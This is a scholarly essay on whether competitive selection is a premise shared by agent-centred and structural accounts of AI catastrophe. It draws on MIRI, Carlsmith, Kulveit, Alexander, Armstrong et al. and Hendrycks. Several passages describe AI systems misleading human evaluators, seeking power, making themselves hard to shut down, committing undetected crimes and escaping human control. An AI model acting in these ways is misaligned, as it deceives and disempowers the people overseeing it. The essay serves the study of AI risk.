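# Competitive selection as a possible shared premise of agent-centred and structural accounts of AI risk

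## The two accounts of AI risk and the question of a shared premise

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think humanity could permanently lose control over its future, but they disagree about how. On the agent-centred account, the main danger is AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and gain power to achieve them. On the structural account, the main danger is that interactions among firms, states and AI systems could leave humans without control, even if no such system is the cause. Writers of both kinds appeal to competition, often in similar words. They argue that whoever hands more over to machines gets ahead, and that humans eventually control little. If both accounts rest on this premise, evidence against it, or a policy that made it false, would weaken both.

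### An agent with the wrong goals

*The Problem* (2025), an introduction by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a compact statement of the agent-centred account. Its argument begins with AI companies wanting to sell AI that can finish long, complicated tasks. Plans for such tasks keep running into obstacles, so a system that finishes them has to look for another way whenever something blocks it. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which adapts its tactics to every reply but always plays to win. Developers, however, cannot reliably choose the goal that a trained system ends up with, because training corrects the behaviour they can observe and leaves the inner workings largely opaque. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal (a thesis called instrumental convergence), and people who might switch the system off or change its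 goal stand in its way. If the system is far more capable than those people, they lose. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the argument into premises that a critic can attack one at a time. According to the argument, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a bearable cost and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the unsafe agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, the problem will grow until all of humanity has lost power, and that outcome will be a catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so rejecting any one of them blocks the conclusion. Thorstad's *Instrumental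 convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reproduces the list and disputes the step from unsafe agents to power-seeking. The list does not mention competition by name, and the premise about incentives comes closest to it.

In this argument, an agent is unsafe because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people it works for want. Authors differ over where the fault lies. Thorstad quotes one definition of misalignment as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and another, Carlsmith's, as unintended behaviour that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), counts only harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent as misalignment, and calls harm that it causes unknowingly a mistake.

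Misalignment has at least two known sources, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment for each. Sometimes developers reward a goal that is a poor substitute for the one they intend. In one study, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate. Other times, a system learns the wrong thing from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

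These are small failures, and Thorstad reasonably points out the gap between them and a catastrophe. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. The agent-centred account requires a much worse failure, such as a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values another goal so highly that it would accept disempowerment to achieve it.

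### Harm without a culprit

The structural account holds that humans could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. On this account, a firm that lets AI make its decisions works faster and more cheaply than one that waits for human approval, so its rivals must do the same or lose business. As AI takes over people's labour and then their judgement, people lose the wages, expertise and bargaining power that let them steer firms and governments. Anyone who sees the danger and stops alone falls behind those who continue.

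Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version. In their view economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people's work, and that need is what AI removes. The process requires no coordinated grab for power by AI systems, and methods that align each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it. (Kulveit and colleagues also speak of "misaligned" economies and states. That wider use makes the structural account a story about misalignment by definition, so it is safer to keep the word for AI systems.)

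*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, whether or not an AI system acquires it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" versions, in which they do not.

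The word "structural" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short essay for the legal and security site Lawfare. At the time, analysts mostly sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where a person does harm with the technology, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. Their example is the European railways of 1914, which nobody misused and which ran as intended. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but disputed reading this helped to bring on the First World War.

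Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the categories by asking what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Changing a malicious person's motives or access could greatly reduce the danger of misuse, and a more careful engineer could do the same for an accident. A risk is structural when changing any one agent would leave the danger about the same. They compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

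An apparent accident can have structural causes too. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

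Structural risk in this sense covers more than the structural account does. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's cases is a nuclear crisis in which AI has made it easier to find an enemy's submarines and missiles, so each side feels pressed to strike early. Such a crisis could be disastrous without humans permanently losing control. The structural account is the more specific claim that interactions of this kind can take control away from humans for good. Shah and colleagues keep Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 idea almost intact. They define structural risks as harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented, and they expect many real cases to mix several kinds of risk.

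The step most open to attack is the last one, that nobody can stop, because the argument shows only that nobody can stop *alone*. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. There is some historical support for this objection, since new technologies have regularly provoked conflict and changed course because of it. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that companies profiting from automation will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Whether that would be enough to defeat organised resistance is an empirical question that neither side has settled.

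### The claim about competition

The two accounts seem to share the premise that competition selects for systems and institutions that escape human control. On this view, AI systems, firms and governments compete for customers, money or security. Those under looser human control tend to do better, and over time they crowd out the rest.

Something like competitive selection is easy to find in structural accounts of AI risk. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories of human extinction with no single culprit and names competitive pressure to produce as the process behind them.

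Agent-centred writers also mention competition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors, warns chiefly of agents that escape human control, but adds that developers under competitive pressure may take less care, which raises the risk. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects those who deploy AI to face similar pressure to spend less on safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that natural selection among AI systems will produce selfish agents, which would directly link the two accounts.

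Critch regards the two ways of explaining a catastrophe as compatible, much as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the human body. He is probably right that they are compatible, but two arguments can both be sound and both refer to competition without depending on the same fact about it.

The shared vocabulary of competition and selection can also easily make different claims look like one theory. For Bengio and his colleagues, competition makes developers hurry. In the sentence from Kulveit and colleagues, it removes the actors who hold back. MIRI uses natural selection as an analogy for training. Evolution favoured whatever spread human genes, but humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until the invention of junk food. The analogy illustrates how training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, and it involves no competition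 between firms. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry treats evolution and instrumental convergence as separate routes to a dangerous AI. In his account, the outcome of the evolutionary route depends on what the environment rewards and who controls reproduction.

### What it takes to share a premise

In the BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos said that a large scientific theory has a "hard core" of claims that its adherents will not give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The hard core of Newton's physics is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps these laws and checks whether the atmosphere has distorted the observation, or supposes that an undiscovered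 planet is pulling on it.

Logic permits scientists to keep a theory after a prediction fails. To predict what will be in the sky tonight, an astronomer needs both the theory's laws and assumptions about the positions and masses of the bodies involved. If the prediction fails, at least one of these must be false, but the failure does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory. Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

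The distinction between core and belt applies to both accounts of AI risk, although neither is a theory on the scale of Newton's and neither can be used to date a catastrophe as Halley dated the return of his comet. A core premise is a claim that cannot be removed from an argument without making it a different argument. In the agent-centred account, the idea that AI systems will pursue goals of their own is a core premise. Carlsmith's year, 2070, belongs to the belt, because the argument would be recognisably the same with 2100 in its place. The core of the structural account includes the premise that there are several actors whose choices constrain one another, but it hardly matters to that account whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

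If both accounts have as a core premise that competition favours what escapes human control, a good demonstration that it does not would count against both. If the claim belongs to the protective belt of one account, defenders of that account can replace it with another assumption, as the Newtonian does by positing an unseen planet. Counting how often authors mention competition will not distinguish these cases, because people often mention belt assumptions too.

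Three questions will. Together they make up the shared-premise test:

1. Does each account fail without the premise?
2. Does the premise mean the same in both?
3. Would evidence against it damage both?

The last question is needed even when the answer to the others is yes, because two arguments can rely on the same premise at different strengths. One may need competition to give a large and lasting advantage to whatever escapes control, while the other needs only a slight advantage. Evidence that the advantage is real but small would then defeat the first argument but not the second. The question also departs slightly from Lakatos, who described how scientists protect their core assumptions from contrary evidence. This question is about how the evidence should affect the argument, regardless of how its defenders respond.

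An everyday example illustrates the test. Two neighbours both predict that the village bakery will close, and both say this is because young people are leaving. Anna means that the baker is nearly seventy and will find no one to take over. Ben means that there are fewer customers every year, though his main reason is the new supermarket, which sells bread at half the price. Then the council publishes figures showing that young people are staying after all. This weakens Anna's prediction, because the baker may well find a successor. Ben can still defend his by citing the supermarket. The neighbours gave the same reason in the same words, but they meant different things by it, and only Anna's prediction depended on it.

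It would have been different if Anna and Ben had both started from a rumour that the landlord was about to demolish the building. Anna would have expected the baker to retire rather than move, and Ben would have expected her to lose her customers if she moved. They would still have disagreed about how the bakery would end, but a letter from the landlord denying the rumour would have refuted them both.

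## How selection works and how it differs from incentives

The word "selects" in the claim that competition selects for what escapes human control comes from evolutionary biology, where selection has a fairly exact meaning. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

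1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, functioning or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples. Wolves differ in leg length, long-legged wolves catch more prey and raise more pups, and those pups grow up long-legged too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. This would not happen if all wolves had legs of the same length, if prey were so slow that long legs brought no extra pups, or if a pup's leg length depended only on the weather in its first spring.

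The conditions do not mention genes. Lewontin notes that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents for cultural reasons, and he applies the same reasoning to molecules, cells and whole populations. The term "selection" can therefore apply literally to firms or computer programs. Which traits spread depends on the environment, so the conditions alone cannot be used to predict them, and writers on AI dispute whether the conditions are enough to predict that AI systems will be selfish.

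The conditions do not include competition for scarce resources. Darwin came to his theory by reading Malthus on overpopulation, but Lewontin argues that scarcity is not essential to it. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use up and one divides faster, its share of the population rises, although it takes nothing from the other.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose a population contains two types, and each member of the fitter type leaves on average (1 + *s*) times as many copies as each member of the ordinary type. The number *s* measures the selection pressure, meaning the size of the advantage. The odds are the number of the fitter type divided by the number of the ordinary type, and they multiply by (1 + *s*) each generation. Anything that affects both types equally, such as a bad winter, cancels out of the ratio, so the rule holds whether the population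 is growing or shrinking.

A fitter type with a 1% share starts at odds of 1 to 99, so its odds must grow 99-fold to reach parity. This takes ln 99 / ln(1 + *s*) generations, or about 48 with a 10% advantage (*s* = 0.1) and about 462 with a 1% advantage (*s* = 0.01). At *s* = 0.1, the type's share grows slowly at first, reaching only 9% after 24 generations, half the time it needs to reach parity. It reaches 99% about 48 generations after parity.

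Real advantages can be far larger. Lewontin describes a case in evening primroses where pollen carrying one version of a gene beats pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1. At that rate, a 1% share would grow to half in fewer than five generations. He also reports test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. With a chemical present that interferes with copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant would go from 1% to half in about 26 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Selection pressure therefore depends on a variant's surroundings as well as on the variant itself, and people who control the surroundings can change it.

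The rule assumes perfect heredity, which matters a lot outside biology. At *s* = 0.1, the fitter type cannot spread, even when it is rare, if more than about 9% of its copies turn out to be of the ordinary type, because these failures cancel out its extra copies. At *s* = 0.01, the limit is about 1%. A type with a weak advantage therefore needs very faithful copying to spread, and a company that opens a second office or trains a new manager rarely copies itself that faithfully.

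The rule also assumes that *s* stays constant. Some traits help only while they are rare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a population with such a trait can settle at an even mixture and stop changing. The assumption that a 1% advantage will last for 462 generations therefore needs evidence. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, criticises appeals to Malthus on similar grounds. General poverty follows if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and time is unlimited, but it is a mistake to assume that those premises held at any particular point in history.

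### Evolution against what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied evolutionary reasoning to the long-term future, well before the current debate about AI. He argued against the view that evolution, having produced minds, language and rising prosperity, will go on producing valuable things. Part of his argument is that the past is weak evidence for this view. Observers exist only on planets where evolution went well, so they would find a record of success even if success were very rare.

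His scenarios involve "uploads", human minds running on computers. In one, uploads can hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally to make decisions about their own lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient, and more efficient uploads gradually replace them. The result could be a rich and intricate society with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the other, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because humour, love, games and music no longer help anyone to multiply.

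Bostrom gives two reasons why people today generally live above subsistence: most do not want as many descendants as possible, and human reproduction is slow. Digital minds could reproduce much faster, since a copy needs no childhood, and a population of uploads might double in days. Even if most uploads did not want to multiply, the few who did, together with their copies, would soon be the majority. Economic growth could not keep up, and average income would fall towards subsistence.

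Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and leisure "eudaemonic", and describes two ways others could outcompete them. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. The slower strain in Lewontin's broth is an example of the second, milder outcome, because it keeps growing but becomes a negligible part of the whole. Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to agents that don't have such lives. People who care mainly about their own safety may mind it much less, if the majority leaves them alone.

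Bostrom does not predict either scenario. He says nobody knows whether consciousness and play will be a handicap in the future, and he mentions ways the less efficient might survive even a war, for instance by joining the winning alliance on good terms. If evolution does run in this direction, he argues, people would have to change what it rewards, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising human-like minds. A single country could not do so for long, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it. He therefore thinks the remedy requires a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers.

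### Replacement and foresight

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom remarks that a power that expects its rivals to outcompete it may immediately give up humane activities that put it at a competitive disadvantage, before those rivals overrun it. Selection would eventually have produced the same outcome, but here it comes earlier and no power has disappeared. The power has instead responded to an incentive, which is a reason for an existing actor to change its behaviour.

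Suppose that only two of a town's twenty shops open on Sundays, and ten years later all twenty do. This may be the result of selection, if the other eighteen lost customers and closed, and the people who took over the premises copied the two successful shops. It could also be the result of an incentive, if the same twenty owners are still there and eighteen of them decided to open on Sundays after noticing how busy their neighbours were. The opening hours are the same in both cases, but anyone could tell which had happened by checking whether the owners had changed.

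Incentives can change behaviour within a week, while selection takes effect only after someone fails and someone else replaces them. Incentives also depend on what people believe. A shopkeeper who wrongly thinks that everyone else is about to open on Sundays may open as well, whereas bacteria divide at the same speed whatever anyone thinks. Most importantly, incentives can change what people do without changing what they want. Eighteen owners who open reluctantly would still vote for a law that closed every shop on Sundays, but the law loses their support if they are replaced by owners who do not mind Sunday work.

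Selection and incentives often support each other. The threat of bankruptcy is an incentive only because firms do sometimes go bankrupt, so a few bankruptcies can lead many other firms to adjust. Imitation is harder to classify. When a shop copies its neighbour's opening hours, one practice replaces another without any shop being replaced, and practices can vary, succeed and spread just as long legs can among wolves. Whether the change counts as selection depends on whether the population is shops or practices, so a claim about selection is incomplete unless it names its population.

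### Meditations on Moloch

The best-known essay on competitive traps among people who worry about AI is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god to whom, by tradition, parents sacrificed their children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for situations that everybody hates and nobody can end alone, which he also calls multipolar traps. Each competitor can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value, but once all of them have done so, nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone.

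One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms that would each earn $1,000 a month without pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month, so pollution wipes out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farmer installs one, each earns $700. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply to the essay, gives the figures for what happens if one farmer then switches his filter off: he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too. They sign a pact, but somebody breaks it, and the lake fills with waste again.

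Switching off a filter saves a farmer $300 and costs him $1 in extra pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. This is a story about incentives, because nobody goes out of business. The same farmers are there at the end, all wishing they still had clean water. Selection would begin only once more than 700 farms had switched off their filters. Any farmer who kept his running would then lose money each month and might eventually have to sell.

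Alexander's island of rats works differently. The rats arrive to plentiful food and spend their spare time making art, until their descendants fill the island and food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no artists remain. Once the sect has given up art, no rat needs to change its mind for this to happen. The rats differ, the difference affects survival, and the young take after their parents, so all of Lewontin's conditions hold. The conditions also hold for Alexander's example of cancer, in which cells that put their resources into copying themselves crowd out cells that cooperate with the rest of the body.

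Some of his other cases involve incentives, some involve selection, and some involve both. The prisoner's dilemma involves only incentives, and so does his case of families who all take on a second income to bid for houses near good schools and end up with the same houses as before. He presents the spread of agriculture as selection among peoples, in which farmers displaced hunter-gatherers even though the farmers' lives may have been worse. Arms races are mostly a matter of incentives, because states buy weapons to avoid the consequences of being unarmed. The case of the factory owner who would like to pay higher wages involves both, since he keeps wages down for fear of bankruptcy and more generous rivals may have gone bankrupt. Elections also involve both, because politicians change their positions to keep their seats and voters replace some of those who do not.

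In Alexander's general description of the trap, competitors who refuse the sacrifice die out. This fits the rats much better than the fish farmers. He partly recognises the difference by separating out cases where competition is too weak to ruin anyone, such as scientists who keep using poor statistical methods because better ones would produce less exciting results. But competition can also be intense without replacing the competitors. His list of intense competitions includes the prisoners and the house-hunting families, none of whom disappear.

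Alexander also asks why the world is not already much worse, and identifies four restraints on competition. Surplus resources let people do things that do not help them compete. Physical limits make some sacrifices counterproductive, as when a slaveholder gets less work out of slaves who do not sleep. Firms and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters to win. People can also coordinate through governments, guilds, customs and friendships. Alexander fears that technology will remove most of these restraints. For example, a coffee plantation treats its pickers tolerably because it needs them, and it would no longer need them if a machine could pick coffee more cheaply.

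*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that real people are neither as selfish nor as isolated as the stories require. They play the same games repeatedly with the same partners, and they talk to each other. Rival firms sometimes merge instead of competing until one fails, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000. The reply also rejects Alexander's comparison of capitalism with evolution, because managers can anticipate shortages and learn from unrelated firms, whereas evolution has no foresight.

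These are good objections to stories like the fish farm. Farmers who meet at the same market every week could probably keep up a pact enforced by fines for longer than Alexander allows. The objections are weaker where newcomers who never signed the pact keep arriving, or where competitors multiply faster than anyone can negotiate. Foresight lets competitors see the value of an agreement, but it also makes Bostrom's humane powers give up early.

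### A race that replaces nobody

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models incentives of this kind mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as it should, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

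A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ, a number that describes the technology, is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth its safety level times *e*. But in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, its risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), so each team chooses that level, or complete safety if the figure exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses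 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Teams that know only their own capability behave differently according to their strength. Strong teams are likely to win anyway and take fewer risks, while weak ones gamble. If everybody's capability is public, all that matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up. The leader lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up would not find it worth taking the risks needed to overtake, which in a close race means taking hardly any precautions. For μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

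| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. Adding teams raises the risk when teams know either no team's capability or every team's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk if μ is low but lowers it if μ is high, because only weak teams then gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

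Less intuitively, risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on enmity and on μ. Public knowledge is safer in the low-enmity columns of the table, but with two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 42%, against 33% when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues put most of their practical hopes in building trust and merging teams, and are more guarded about secrecy, which can get in the way of trust.

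Although the teams differ and one of them wins, the model contains no selection, because the race happens only once and nothing copies the winner. Telling the teams about one another changes the risk without changing any team's capability or goals, which confirms that selection is not at work. One could add selection by running the race many times and letting investors fund new teams that resemble the last winner. The remedies might then work less well, because less hostile teams take more precautions and so lose more often. Over many rounds, more hostile teams could replace them. How closely real AI developers resemble either version is an empirical question.

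### Four things that competition can select

When writers on AI say that competition selects for something, they may have any of four populations in mind.

| What varies | Selector | Form of copying | Fate of the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours in training | A score chosen by the developer | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent in the same system | They become rare |
| Products in a market | Buyers | Developers run more copies and build successors, and rivals imitate | Developers withdraw them |
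| Firms or states in rivalry | Customers and investors, or military and economic strength | Growth, takeover and imitation | Bankruptcy, absorption or conquest |
| Self-copying programs | Whatever computers and defences they meet | The programs copy themselves | Deletion, or no computer to run on |

Selection of behaviours happens inside a single AI system. The system tries different answers, and training adjusts it so that answers like the high-scoring ones come up more often. Some simple learning rules multiply the odds of the better answer by a fixed factor at each step, as in the two-type rule. Systems that learned to convince human evaluators without becoming more accurate went through this kind of selection. It doesn't depend on rivalry between companies, so it would also happen when a monopolist trained a system.

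Products come closer to the ordinary idea of competition, but people both choose and copy them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems on the market may meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but still call this an atypical case of natural selection. Wolves inherit their traits from two parents and change in small steps, whereas engineers borrow ideas from any competitor and sometimes discard a design and start again. The more engineers do this, the less the process resembles one in which a fitter lineage slowly displaces the others.

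Firms and states fit the conditions even less well. Boudry and Friederich list empires among the marginal cases, because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. Firms have nothing like faithful copying, so a change of management can erase a firm's advantage, and they have no obvious counterpart to the 48 generations in the worked example. Rivalry can still do harm, since a conquered state is gone whether or not the victor reproduces. But much of what people call selection among firms may be firms responding to incentives.

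Of the four, only self-copying programs can multiply without anyone's decision, and even they do not necessarily evolve. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses spread without any source of variation, so the copies do not improve. A self-copying program that could also alter its copies, or that other software altered, would meet all of Lewontin's conditions, and its generations might last minutes.

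Success in one of these populations can mean failure in another. Lewontin describes a mould in which a mutant particle inside the cell multiplies faster than the normal one. But a mould that contains only mutant particles dies, so the mutant never takes over. Similarly, an AI system's habit of flattering people could spread during training because evaluators reward it, and then make the product fail when customers find that the advice is bad.

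## The argument that competition breeds selfish AI agents

Selection need not push AI in any one direction, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks that it probably will. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armies will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish. As a list of premises, his argument runs as follows:

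1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition makes firms and armies hand decisions over to AI, so human wishes have less and less influence on which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. Therefore, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

The first premise is easy to satisfy. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems because users want different things. For heredity, he requires only some resemblance between earlier and later systems. Engineers can produce it by adapting an old model, imitating a competitor's, or reusing old data and designs to train a new one from scratch. Hendrycks points out that languages, car designs and musical genres also evolve in this sense. Musical genres evolve without being dangerous, so the danger has to come from the other premises.

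He illustrates the second premise with a company that uses AI to write advertisements. Employees check every advertisement at first, but after a year without a serious mistake, the checking looks like a waste of money. The company then lets the AI plan whole campaigns, and eventually gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that keep more people involved fall behind. Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. Leaders who put the risk of losing control of autonomous weapons at 10% may well accept it if they are certain to lose a war without the weapons.

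The third premise concerns the AI systems themselves. Suppose one owner tells an AI never to break the law, and another tells an AI not to get caught breaking it. The second system has every option the first has, plus crimes it expects to go undetected. The two may behave identically for months, but the second has an advantage whenever it can gain from an undetected crime. Hendrycks reasons similarly about shutdown. If one system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient, the second is more likely to be running a year later.

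Such advantages may be small, but they could spread quickly because AI generations could be very short. A rare variant with a 1% advantage would take 462 generations to become as common as its competitors. That is more than 11,000 years for humans, but less than eight hours for programs that copy themselves once a minute. However, Hendrycks does not show that AI systems would copy themselves faithfully enough, or keep an advantage long enough, for this to happen.

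### Selfishness without a motive

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information, such as its genes or code, often at the expense of others. The word ordinarily describes a motive, but behaviour can be selfish in this sense without malice. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner.

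*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI system can be selfish in this sense without knowing what a human is. Examples include a system that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job, and one that helps engineers build more capable AI that they understand less well. An AI that is generous to other AIs but not to people would still count as selfish, much as a bee that dies defending its hive helps to spread the genes it shares with the other bees.

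An agent can be selfish in this sense without seeking power. An agent that hoards everything it can get may leave fewer descendants than one that puts its resources into offspring. Hendrycks therefore distinguishes selfishness from power-seeking and self-preservation, although he expects the three to occur together often.

### Why bats share blood and AIs might not

Natural selection has also produced a good deal of altruism. Vampire bats feed hungry group members, and worker ants spend their lives raising another ant's young. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms behind such behaviour and argues that none would make AI agents altruistic toward humans.

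Biologists explain much altruism by kinship. A tendency to help relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks misstates this inequality, but the correct version supports his argument, because *r* between an AI and a human is practically zero and an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs. He remarks that people are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and would not want AIs to treat them as people treat cows.

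Reciprocity may lead an animal to help others that are not its kin, because it expects a favour in return or because a good reputation brings help from third parties. But this works only while the other side has something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks that very capable AIs would have about as little to gain from people. Competition between groups would not favour cooperation with people either, since a group of AIs that included humans would lose to one that did not.

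He also discusses the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. Relying on it requires believing that reason can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and that AIs will act on them. He doubts all three. An AI that wanted to maximise pleasure might conclude that humans use too much energy, and replace them with digital minds that need less energy to enjoy themselves.

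The argument about reciprocity is weaker than it looks for the near future. As long as people own the power stations and decide which programs run, they have a great deal to offer an AI, and Hendrycks grants that reciprocity makes sense as long as humans can benefit AIs. His third premise therefore depends on his second, because selection turns against humans only after they have given up most of what they could offer AIs.

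### Remedies at two levels

Hendrycks offers several partial solutions, which he compares to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes in different places, so a stack of them lets little through.

Some of the safeguards apply to individual AI systems. Developers can reward better behaviour in training, but rewards often have unintended effects. In a story he tells from 1908, Parisians gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and the dog began pushing children in. He suggests having an AI simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain over what it should do. A separate module could act as an artificial conscience by blocking immoral actions before the AI takes them, and other tools could let people inspect a system's inner workings for signs of deception.

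The other proposals concern the environment in which AI systems compete. AIs could form a "Leviathan", a coalition that restrains any member trying to dominate the others, as groups of early humans restrained would-be tyrants. Hendrycks recognises that the coalition might turn on humans. He wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to wait several decades before granting AIs rights, because rights would make it harder to remove dangerous systems. Above all, he urges companies and states to cooperate closely enough to end the competitive pressure.

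### How the argument joins the two accounts

In the lecture slides for *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks describes a causal chain with three steps: competition gives people reasons to reduce human control, it creates misaligned agents, and those agents undermine human control further. The chain begins with the competition described in the structural account and produces the misaligned agents described in the agent-centred one. The last step also reinforces the first, because AIs that help design their successors leave people with less say over the next generation.

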